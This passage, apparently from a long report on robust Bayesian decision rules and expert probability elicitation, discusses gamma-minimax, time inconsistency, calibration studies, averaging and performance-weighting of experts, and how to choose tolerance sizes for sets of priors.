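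Looking ahead helps less under maximality, which compares two actions only by the difference between their payoffs. Accepting the rain bet changes her payoff by the same amount whether or not she holds the dry bet, so the rain bet stays optional either way. Elga's argument seems stronger against the permissive rules than against gamma-minimax.

### Choosing before or after the data

Gamma-minimax can lead to different actions depending on whether an analyst applies it before or after seeing the data. Before the data, she applies it to whole plans, such as "take the precaution if the sign appears". After the data, she updates every prior and picks the action whose largest expected loss over the posteriors is smallest, a procedure called conditional gamma-minimax. With a single prior, both procedures always give the same result, because a plan's expected loss is the average of its expected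 losses after each possible observation. With a set of priors, the results can differ because the worst prior may depend on the observation.

In the warning-sign example, the plan that minimizes the largest expected loss matches what conditional gamma-minimax recommends after each observation. At a tolerance of 0.05, the largest expected loss is 1 for always taking the precaution, 1.38 for never taking it, and 0.82 for taking it only if the sign appears. The same prior probability, 6.9%, is the worst both for any plan that might decline the precaution and after either observation is made.

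In the fair coin example from the discussion of dilation, the best plan made before the toss differs from the choice conditional gamma-minimax makes after it. At a tolerance of 0.02, the probability of harm is at most 3.96% before the toss and at most 5.8% after it, whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, the best plan is to decline the precaution regardless of the result, with a largest expected loss of 0.79. After the toss, the largest expected loss from declining is 1.17, so conditional gamma-minimax selects the precaution. An agent who expects to use the conditional rule would therefore accept an added loss of up to 0.21 to avoid seeing a coin that she considers irrelevant.

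*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) calls such reversals time inconsistency and also discusses cases in which the best plan ignores the data, as the plan to decline does here. The reversal happens because the conditional rule assumes two contaminations that cannot both be present in full, one entirely on "harm and heads" and the other entirely on "harm and tails". A plan made before the toss is evaluated under one prior at a time, and no single prior in the set gives 5.8% in both cases.

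That seems a good reason to prefer the plan. Following it after the coin has landed also has a Bayesian defense. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that a gamma-minimax plan is based on a least favorable prior in the set, and that updating this prior justifies each action in the plan. In the coin example, this prior splits the contamination evenly between "harm and heads" and "harm and tails", so the probability of harm stays at 3.96% after either result and declining is still right. The analyst can then ask whether she finds that prior believable.

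Another solution is to enlarge the set until the two procedures agree. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call a set "rectangular" if it contains every prior formed by combining one of its predictions for the data with any of its posteriors after each observation. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that rectangular sets make minimax choices consistent over time, provided every observation is possible. But in the coin example, the enlarged set must contain a prior that gives a 5.8% probability of harm whether the coin lands heads or tails, and therefore 5.8% before the toss, which is above the analyst's limit of 3.96%.

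### When the conditional rule is justified

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that using conditional gamma-minimax is equivalent to planning with an enlarged set of joint beliefs about the data and the unknown state. He argues that the rule is acceptable only if this enlargement leaves the original set of priors over states unchanged.

His example is a policy that a decision maker can approve or reject. In a study population, the policy's effect is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. In the target population, the effect is within 1 of that value, so it lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The decision maker also believes that the effect in the target population is zero on average. Suppose the data indicate the correct sign with 90% probability, and approving gives a loss equal to minus the effect.

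Before the data arrive, approving the policy regardless of what they show has an expected loss of zero under every prior. The conditional rule gives the same plan an average expected loss of 0.8. After bad news, the worst prior has possible effects of −3 and +3, and the expected loss is 2.4. After good news, the worst prior has possible effects of −1 and +1, and the expected loss is −0.8. The rule has combined two priors, each with an average effect of zero, into a belief with a nonzero average effect, which the decision maker had ruled out.

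Lim assumes that all the priors in the set predict the data equally well. He proves that the enlargement adds no new priors over states exactly when the set fixes the probability of each group of states that the data cannot distinguish and lets beliefs within each group vary separately. Conditional gamma-minimax is then more cautious only about matters on which the data provide no information. Under this condition, Lim also proves that a more informative experiment is never worth less than a less informative one, so an agent who uses the conditional rule has no reason to refuse free information.

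Some contamination sets pass this test. Suppose the harm costs either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and the warning sign gives no information about which. If an analyst is sure of the 2% but applies a tolerance of 0.05 to the split between mild and severe harm, the resulting set has the right structure. The average cost of the harm can be anything from 19.5 to 20.5, both before and after the sign. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) builds sets for economic models in a similar way, with a single prior for whatever the data can reveal and a Kullback–Leibler ball for the rest. Lim's theorem supports the paper's use of the conditional rule.

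The contamination set around the 2% itself does not have this structure, because the warning sign helps to distinguish harm from no harm. The probability of the sign ranges from 10.8% to 12.8% across the set's priors, so they do not even predict the data equally well. Lim's theorem therefore cannot justify using the conditional rule for the precaution, though the rule gives the same answer as planning ahead in that example.

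### Arbitrary edges and extreme priors

An analyst who uses a set of priors because nothing justifies exactly 2% must still choose the set's bounds, and nothing justifies exactly 1.9% and 6.9% either. With a tolerance of 0.03 instead of 0.05, every rule would decline the precaution. The usual defense is that the bounds matter only when a small change in them would alter the decision, and the break-even tolerance shows how close that point is. This defense works well for reporting how robust a decision is, but when the tolerance is near the break-even point, the choice still depends on an arbitrary number.

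The permissive rules are especially sensitive to the edges of the set of priors, because one prior is enough to make an action permissible. At a tolerance of 0.032, the highest probability of harm is just over 5.1%, and that alone makes the precaution permissible. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that the plausibility of priors declines gradually, with no sharp line between plausible and implausible ones. A slightly narrower boundary would exclude the most extreme priors, yet under maximality those priors can determine which actions are permissible.

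Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the indirect effects of our actions may matter far more than the direct ones, and that we can hardly predict them. A set of priors that reflects this uncertainty will probably include some on which a seemingly good action turns out badly. Maximality then no longer requires us to prefer that action to its alternatives. Mogensen concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that gives due weight to both the long-term future and the depth of our uncertainty while still supporting the usual priorities of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources.

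Someone who accepts maximality can accept this conclusion, since a rule is not wrong just because it permits many options. But the rule then gives little guidance when people most need it.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, study a version of robust satisficing that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use for long-term planning. The researchers look for actions that perform well enough across a wide range of plausible scenarios. In one application, Robalino and Lempert used a computer model to compare carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two. They sampled 1,611 combinations of uncertain inputs, measured each policy's regret, and looked for conditions under which that regret stayed low. Combining the tax with subsidies could do better than the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and either learned from using new technologies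 or made them cheaper by adopting them widely.

Suppose a regret of up to 0.2 is good enough in the decision about the precaution. Declining meets this standard when the probability of harm is at most 6%, which covers 82% of the range from 1.9% to 6.9%. Taking the precaution meets it when the probability is at least 4%, which covers 58% of the range. By this measure, declining is more robust, even though the range includes probabilities that favor the precaution.

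But these percentages treat equal parts of the range as equally important, which looks much like assuming that every probability in it is equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the concern that a measure of robustness may amount to a probability distribution, which the method was supposed to do without, but they suggest that this concern can be answered. They also ask why an action should only have to be good enough, and compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

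### The case for a single prior

*A note against the maximality rule* observes that a strict Bayesian would avoid all these rules by averaging over the priors in the set, which gives precise probabilities. Someone who must decide about the precaution will act as if the probability of harm were either above or below 5%. She usually has some idea of which priors are more plausible, and unlike the four rules, averaging uses this information.

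To decide on the precaution, the analyst only has to judge whether q, the probability of harm if the expert's answer is worthless, is above 62%. Averaging the priors also avoids the problems with sequences of choices, because an agent with one prior accepts at least one of Elga's bets, never pays to avoid information, and has no reason to abandon her plan after seeing the data.

Defenders of sets reply that the evidence may give no reason to choose one set of weights over another. Elga, who rejects their conclusion, gives the example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that the next object is toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a set of priors expresses suspended judgment in such cases, which differs from having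 a best guess and little confidence in it.

Elga points out that a Bayesian can require each person to have an exact probability while accepting that different people can reasonably reach different ones from the same evidence. This seems the best answer to the charge of false precision. Averaging also seems the better way to decide about the precaution, since people must take it or decline it even if they suspend judgment. The set is still useful for comparing people's choices. If one analyst's average is 4% and a colleague's is 6%, the first will decline the precaution and the second will take it, and both may have responded reasonably to the expert's 2%.

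## How accurate directly elicited probabilities are

Whether analysts average the priors in a set or keep them separate, they need to know how far an expert's stated probability of 2% is likely to be from the truth. Researchers have tested people's probability estimates since the 1960s, mostly with questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Experts usually give ranges for unknown quantities that are far too narrow, and people give quite different numbers for small probabilities on different response scales. Averaging several experts' estimates improves accuracy, and giving more weight to experts who score well on test questions probably does too. But most of this evidence comes from questions that are nothing like questions about rare harms.

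### How an answer can be wrong

An analyst can elicit a probability directly, by asking the expert for the chance of a breach this year, for example, or indirectly, by working it out from the expert's answers to other questions. The bets described earlier are indirect, and so are SHELF's questions about medians and quartiles, where the analyst fixes the probability and the expert supplies the value.

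Answers to either kind of question can be poorly calibrated, meaning that events the expert gives a 2% probability happen much more or less often than 2% of the time. They can be incoherent, as when she gives 2% to a breach and 95% to no breach. They can be unreliable, as when she gives a different number next month without having learned anything new. They can also depend on how the analyst asks the question. Checking calibration requires knowing which events happened, but the analyst can check for the other faults by comparing the expert's answers with each other.

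Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 20% of days can say "20%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = f(1 − f) + CI − DI

Here f is the share of events that happen. CI is the calibration error, the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often events given that probability happen. DI measures discrimination, or how much those frequencies differ from one stated probability to another. For the rain forecaster, CI and DI are both zero, and the score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A perfect forecaster has a DI of 0.16 and a score of zero.

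### Ranges that are too narrow

If an expert gives a 90% range for each of many quantities, about 90% of the true values should fall inside. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that only 30% to 60% do in most experiments. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other.

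On questions about percentages, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the true value but were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled. On questions about quantities, the experts did somewhat better than the novices, at 43% against 36%. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students greatly overestimated the experts, expecting 75% from them and 48% from novices.

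These experts knew their subject but did not make such estimates for a living. A larger body of evidence comes from professional risk studies collected by researchers at Delft University of Technology and elsewhere. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analyzed roughly 5,000 of the 90% ranges that experts gave in these studies, all for quantities whose true values later became known. Overconfidence differed significantly among studies, experts and questions, so no single correction will suit every expert.

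Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, cover 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. For each expert, they calculated how likely answers as bad as hers would be if her stated probabilities were right. About three-quarters of the experts failed this test, meaning that the chance was below 5%. An expert who answers ten questions fails if five of the true values fall outside her 90% ranges, and sometimes if fewer do. In an earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) note that most panels still had one or two experts who passed.

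Narrow ranges matter when an analyst reads the probability of a harm off the tail of a fitted curve. Suppose the harm happens if a quantity exceeds the expert's 95th percentile, so her curve gives it a probability of 5%. If half of all true values fall outside such experts' 90% ranges, equally often above and below, such harms happen about 25% of the time.

### Asking again and asking another way

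People seem to give fairly consistent probabilities when they answer the same question twice. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (1993) describes an experiment in which people gave probabilities as numbers, odds and pie diagrams, and repeated the task over time. Their judgments were reliable in all three formats, although the stated probabilities fell slightly during the experiment, which the researchers linked to a decline in overconfidence. An expert who says 2% today will therefore probably say something close to it next month, but that consistency doesn't show that 2% is accurate.

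The simplest test of coherence is whether the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. Ariely and colleagues report two experiments, with 21 and 64 participants, in which people saw the true and false versions of each statement at different times. The two probabilities added up to 1.02 on average, which is very close to coherent. People do worse when a question splits an event into several parts, as the Olympic medals question does.

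Directly elicited probabilities also do worse when an indirect question follows the direct one. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected 824 usable probability distributions from 110 students in Turin, then asked which side of the median the students would rather bet on. If the median matches a student's beliefs, the student should have no preference. Yet in 48% of cases the students preferred one side, and the researchers asked them to move the median until they had no preference. Where students had stated the median themselves, 59% of the adjustments went toward the true value and 32% away from it. Where the researchers had worked the median out from other answers, the adjustments were about as likely to go toward the true value as away from it.

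The wording of a question also affects how accurate the elicited range is. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern cites an experiment that elicited 80% ranges in two ways. The ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave both ends together, and 57% of the time when they separately gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high. The two requests are logically equivalent, so at least one set of answers cannot represent what these people believed.

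### Small probabilities and response scales

In three experiments reported in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015), people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and the choice of scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. One possible reason is that people pick a number that feels small or large and pay too little attention to what it means. For example, an answer of 100 means 1% on the "1 in x" scale and 0.1% on the "x in 100,000" scale.

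Persoskie and Downs showed people a risk ladder, a list of other hazards with their probabilities, hoping it would make answers on different scales agree. The ladder reduced the most extreme overestimates of rare events, but the gap between the scales remained.

The response scale also affects professionals' probability judgments. *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* reports a survey in which 409 of the 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law judged how likely patients were to commit harmful acts. Those given a scale with finer divisions among small probabilities gave lower probabilities. Teaching clinicians how to make such judgments did not remove the effect, nor did asking for frequencies instead of probabilities. The low response rate (28%) makes it hard to generalize from the average answers, but it does not easily explain the effect of the scale.

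*Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, which describes two earlier experiments on the same subject, suggests that people do not represent probability consistently and quantitatively in their minds. If that is right, better questions can help only to a limited extent. An expert can misreport an exact belief only if they hold one, and someone whose answer depends on the form of the question may not. This seems a better argument for using a set of priors than the general difficulty of elicitation.

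People tend to overstate the probability of rare events, whatever scale they use. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale" explanation, in which errors near the bottom of the scale are mostly upward because an answer cannot fall below zero. For example, if an expert believes a probability is 1% and her answers stray two percentage points up or down equally often, she will say 3% half the time and 0% the other half, since she cannot say −1%, and her answers will average 1.5%.

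Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that random error can produce both this finding and overconfidence in the same answers, although the two appear to contradict each other. Ariely and colleagues note that in general-knowledge and forecasting tasks, statements to which people give low probabilities usually turn out to be true more often than the probabilities imply. Suppose half of the harms an expert assesses have a true probability of 2% and half have 20%, and she mistakes one kind for the other a fifth of the time. Her average answer for the 2% harms is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, which is too high. But a fifth of the harms she puts at 2% are really at 20%, so 5.6% of the harms she puts at 2% happen, and her answer for these is too low.

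The analyst deciding about the precaution sees the expert's answer, not the true probability, so in this example she should read 2% as 5.6%, just above the decision threshold. The correction depends on the mix of harms the expert assesses. If nearly all of them are really one-in-a-million events, the expert's 2% is much more likely to be too high.

### What better questions achieve

Frequent feedback is associated with the best calibration. Weather forecasters are the standard example because they learn almost daily whether it rained. When US National Weather Service forecasters give a probability of rain, it rains about that often. In laboratory studies that Ferretti and colleagues review, feedback sometimes reduced overconfidence, but the effect varied with task difficulty and the type of judgment. They did not test feedback themselves because it is not feasible for one-off decisions with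 distant outcomes.

They tested three other remedies that decision analysts use. The first was to fix a value and ask for its probability, rather than the reverse. Two earlier studies had found better calibration this way. The second was to ask students to imagine how the truth could lie beyond the limits they had given. The third was to offer hypothetical bets on those limits. For example, a student who was "absolutely sure" of a lower limit could be offered a bet that paid 1 euro if the truth was above it and lost 100 euros if the truth was below it. Anyone who thinks the truth has more than about a 1% chance of being below the limit should refuse.

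None of this helped much. Students revised their limits in only about a third of cases, and half of the true values still fell outside their 90% ranges. Fixing the values led to slightly fewer misses, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Ferretti and colleagues suspect the method failed because the students had already chosen their own highest and lowest values and set them too close together. An analyst could supply the values instead, though students might then treat them as hints.

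A four-step question has given more accurate results. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the limits. This way, she doesn't have to fit her limits to a set level of confidence. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts answered this way and their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time.

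| Form of the question | Share that should fall inside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends at once (Mandelkern) | 80% | 39% |
| Each end separately (Mandelkern) | 80% | 57% |
| Four steps, with experts (*How To Survey Confidence*) | 80% | 68% |
| 90% range, experts on percentages (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | 44% |
| Limits, median and bets or counterarguments (Ferretti and colleagues) | 90% | 50% |

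Only the first two rows compare question forms within one experiment. The four-step figure may be higher partly because its questions were easier or its experts were better.

Whether people give their best guess before or after constructing a range seems to matter little. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, people who constructed the range first were no more accurate on eight of nine tests than people who gave their best guess first, and the order did not affect the calibration of their ranges.

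The four-step question is part of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts answer privately, see each other's answers without names, discuss why they differ and answer again in private. The facilitator then averages the final answers, whereas a SHELF group agrees on one distribution. The hit rate of 68% is evidence for the question format, not for either protocol as a whole. SHELF is especially hard to score because a workshop may produce only one distribution, for a quantity that won't be known for years. Nobody can check the distribution from the health workshop until 2035, and even then there will be only one outcome to compare it with.

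### Averaging several judges

Averaging has a firmer record than any change to the question. Ariely and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 60 Swedish students to 120 questions about randomly chosen pairs of countries, such as which had the larger population. They averaged the probabilities of groups of different sizes:

| Judges | Brier score | Calibration error | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
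| 1 | 0.174 | 0.009 | 82% |
| 6 | 0.148 | 0.034 | 90% |
| 12 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 92% |
| 60 | 0.142 | 0.056 | 95% |

Averaging the probabilities of six judges gives about four-fifths of the improvement in the Brier score. But calibration gets worse, because the averages are too cautious. When the group average was 70%, the statement was true much more than 70% of the time.

The average of several judges' probabilities is not extreme enough when the judges have different information. Suppose a harm has a prior probability of 50%, and two experts with independent evidence each estimate its probability at 2%. Each expert's evidence supports odds of 1:49 for the harm, so together they support odds of 1:2,401, or a probability of about 0.04%, while the average of the two estimates is 2%.

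When all the judges have the same information, averaging mainly removes noise. In another experiment that Ariely and colleagues reanalyzed, people learned to tell male from female skeletons by a measure of bone density, and Bayes' theorem gave the correct probability for each skeleton. Individual answers varied widely, but averages of 20 people's answers were close to the correct values. An analyst who averages experts' probabilities should therefore ask how much evidence the experts share. Averaging will not remove an error they all make in the same direction, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities can remain after averaging.

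When an analyst combines experts' whole distributions, the accuracy of the result depends on whether the analyst averages quantiles or probabilities. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution that covers both ranges. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. Over 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions first.

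### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions from their own field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes two scores.

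The first score, called statistical accuracy, is a p-value. An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write pᵢ for these shares, sᵢ for the shares that actually fell in each interval and N for the number of questions. The analyst calculates

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and finds how often chance alone would produce a result at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the intervals, the score is 0.83. If they fall 2, 3, 2 and 3, so that half lie outside the 90% ranges, it is 0.014.

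The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the usual version gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score. Accuracy usually affects the weights more than informativeness does, because it often varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel. An expert who gives very narrow ranges scores a little higher on informativeness but far lower on accuracy if the true values keep falling outside them.

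A fair test of the model uses questions that did not determine the weights. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions, scored the combined distribution on the rest, and averaged the scores over every such split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

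The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower distributions, not better calibration. On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. Both scores are acceptable, but an analyst who mainly wants to know how much probability to leave in the tail has less reason to prefer performance weights than the 42 wins suggest.

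### The dispute over the classical model

Robert Clemen first asked whether the model's success would carry over to new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to more studies. They found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

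Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads with probability 80%, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the weighted average is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the average gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Likewise, if the analyst removes a head, the average gives the missing head only 32%. Over all ten tosses, this makes the method look about a hundred times worse than it is. The objection seems right for small sets of questions, but it shows only that this test cannot settle whether performance weights are better. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software.

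In *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang found that differences among experts accounted for less variation than either chance or differences among questions. They concluded that choosing experts by their answers to test questions may have limited value.

Cooke and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea, that all the differences between experts are noise. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times and recalculated the scores. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that noise may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein and colleagues, 2021), which studies a geopolitical forecasting tournament, offers some outside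 support, citing growing evidence that forecasters who have been accurate tend to stay accurate.

Experts' weights can be unstable even when the experts really differ. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one, depending on which three questions were left out. They accept that their tests support the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

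Cooke developed the model and co-wrote both of the large validation papers, so more independent tests would be welcome. On present evidence, performance weights seem better than equal weights for a typical panel estimating quantities in its own field. Neither side has been able to check the panels' answers to the questions they were hired to answer, because the true values rarely become known.

### Rare events that happen once

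Testing an expert's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a rare harm provides almost none. Suppose an expert has given 2% to each of ten independent events. The chance that none of them happens is 82% if she is right, and still 60% if the true probability of each is 5%. It takes about 300 such forecasts to tell 2% from 5% with at most roughly a 10% chance of error. For probabilities of one in a thousand, it takes thousands.

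The test questions in the classical model cannot fill this gap. They measure how often the truth falls below an expert's 5th percentile or above her 95th, which is little evidence of whether she can tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance. An expert who is well calibrated about a quantity's ordinary variation may also have no insight into an accident that would take it far outside its usual range.

Calibration also depends on who chose the questions. The Swedish students who judged randomly chosen pairs of countries gave the correct answer a probability above 50% about 82% of the time. When other volunteers had picked the pairs as good tests of general knowledge, the figure was 65%, and averaging the probabilities of 60 judges raised it only to 75%. An analyst who applies an expert's past record to a new harm assumes that the harm resembles the questions in that record. It is hard to say which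 past questions resemble a breach of the company's new security system, which nobody has yet breached.

The analyst can still test the expert's consistency without waiting for a breach, by asking for the same probability on two forms. If the expert says 1 in 50 on one and 300 in 100,000 on the other, the answers differ by a factor of almost seven. Agreement would be weaker evidence about accuracy, since an expert can be wrong by the same amount on both forms.

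## How to choose the size of the tolerance

Berger and Berliner describe ε as the amount of error in the elicited prior that is "deemed possible", so someone has to decide what is possible. An analyst can look at how often experts have been right, how much one expert's answers vary, or how far experts disagree. For a stated probability of 2%, these methods can give tolerances from 0.01 to more than 0.4. The decision about the precaution changes at a tolerance of about 0.03, so the choice of method can determine it.

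### Calibration records

In many studies, about half of the true values fall outside experts' 90% ranges. An analyst who expects the same here needs a set that allows a probability of 0.5 where the expert said 0.9. Under total variation, δ must be at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Under contamination, the lowest probability in the set is (1 − ε) × 0.9, which falls to 0.5 when ε is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. The four-step question produced better-calibrated ranges. Its 80% ranges contained the true value about 68% of the time, so the same calculation gives δ = 0.12 and ε = 0.15.

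With δ at 0.4, the expert's 2% becomes a range from 0 to 42%, which is too wide to help with the decision about the precaution. But the 0.4 comes from events that experts considered 90% likely, which is hardly evidence that events they put at 2% happen 42% of the time. An error measured on the odds scale is a little easier to carry over to small probabilities. Going from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of nine, and the same factor turns 2% into a range from 0.2% to 16%. This is still a guess about how errors at one end of the scale relate to errors at the other.

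A record of how the expert's own small probabilities turned out would be better. In the earlier example of an expert who sometimes mistakes one kind of harm for another, 5.6% of the harms she puts at 2% happen, so δ must be at least 0.036. But a set around 2% with that tolerance has the best estimate, 5.6%, at its edge. It makes more sense to center the set on 5.6% and choose δ to cover whatever the record leaves uncertain.

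### Repeated answers and rounding

Suppose the analyst asks the expert the same question four times and she says 1%, 2%, 2% and 3%. Her answers average 2% and none is more than one percentage point from that average, so δ is 0.01 and the analyst declines the precaution. Asking the question on two different forms is a harder test. The earlier answers of 1 in 50 and 300 in 100,000 differ by 1.7 points, which suggests a δ of 0.017.

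This method measures only reporting error. If the four answers vary at random around a stable belief, their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and more repetitions would reduce that toward zero even if the belief is wrong. The expert may also just remember what she said last time. The spread of her answers is therefore better used as a minimum for the tolerance than as an estimate of it.

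Rounding is easier to quantify. In *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues study trial roulette, in which an expert distributes chips among bins to show how likely each bin is. With 20 chips, each chip is worth 5 percentage points, so rounding can shift a bin's probability by up to 2.5 points. If a harm either happens or doesn't, an expert who gives it a 2% probability puts no chips on it. The analyst can infer that the expert's probability is below 2.5%, which is precise enough to decline the precaution.

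With more bins, rounding errors can add up, as in the earlier example with ten states. If five of ten bins are 2.5 points too high and the other five are 2.5 points too low, δ has to be 0.125.

The expert can also choose the size of the set herself. *Eliciting density ratio classes* proposes asking her the usual questions about quantiles or probabilities but letting her answer with intervals. If she says "between 1% and 4%", her odds run from 1:99 to 1:24, which is a density-ratio set around 2% with a factor of about 2.0. The decision changes only at a factor of 2.6, so the analyst can decline. However, the interval describes only her beliefs, and the right probability may be well outside it.

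### Disagreement between experts

When two experts have given priors, the analyst can center the set on one prior and make the tolerance just large enough to include the other. In one forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while generalists with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. Whichever number is at the center, the tolerance in total variation must be at least 0.0262, the difference between the two probabilities.

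For contamination, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the smallest tolerance at which a set around P includes another distribution Q. It is the largest value, over all events A that P considers possible, of

(P(A) − Q(A)) / P(A)

ε is the largest fraction by which the probability of any event falls from one prior to the other. Going from 0.38% to 3% lowers the probability of no extinction from 99.62% to 97%, a fall of 2.6%, so ε is 0.026. Going from 3% to 0.38% lowers the probability of extinction by 87%, so ε is 0.87. With ε that large, the contamination set around 3% also includes probabilities of extinction as high as 88%, far above either group's median.

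| Set | Size needed to reach 3% from 0.38% | Size needed to reach 0.38% from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Contamination | 0.026 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.026 |
| Density ratio (factor on the odds) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.036 | 0.019 |

Every row describes the same disagreement, so a tolerance can't be interpreted until the analyst names the set and, for some sets, the center. For example, with a tolerance of 0.03 around 3%, the other group's 0.38% is inside the total variation set but far outside the contamination set.

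People who disagree about a small probability usually differ by a factor, so a density-ratio set is the natural choice. It also remains a density-ratio set after updating on evidence, according to the documentation for *DRclass*, a software package for these sets. For a yes-or-no event, two people whose odds differ by a factor of 8.1 still differ by that factor after seeing the same evidence. A contamination tolerance may have to change. If the analyst starts with ε = 0.05 around the expert's 2%, and the warning sign raises her probability to 9.3%, a contamination set around 9.3% needs an ε of about 0.20 to include all the updated priors.

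Disagreement between experts is a poor guide to how wrong their priors are. If two experts give the same wrong prior, the tolerance is zero. Adding an expert can widen the set of priors but never narrow it, so consulting more people can make a decision look less secure, even if they are well informed.

Chen and colleagues describe a construction called discounting that helps when experts may share a mistake. The analyst starts with the set of experts' opinions and contaminates the whole set. If two experts say 2% and 8%, and there is a 5% chance that neither answer is informative, the range runs from 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9%, to 0.95 × 8% + 5%, or 12.6%. The analyst again has to judge the 5%.

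Another option is to do without a tolerance. Vernon and Gosling (2017), in *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses*, propose computing the results for a range of priors, so that each expert can look up the result for their own. This is trivial for the precaution, where everyone below 5% declines. But in a complex model a single run can take hours or weeks, so they run the analysis for a limited number of priors and fit an emulator, a statistical model that predicts the results for other priors and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. This helps experts who each want their own answer, but not a company that must make one decision for all of them.

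### Treating the answers as noisy data

Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, replace the set of priors with a probability model of what the expert believes. The unknown is her whole density f(θ), and her answers are data about it. The analyst's own prior is a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over curves in which the heights at any group of points are jointly normal. In the version that Daneshkhah and colleagues use, the average curve is a normal density g with mean m and variance v, and the heights at two points θ and φ have covariance

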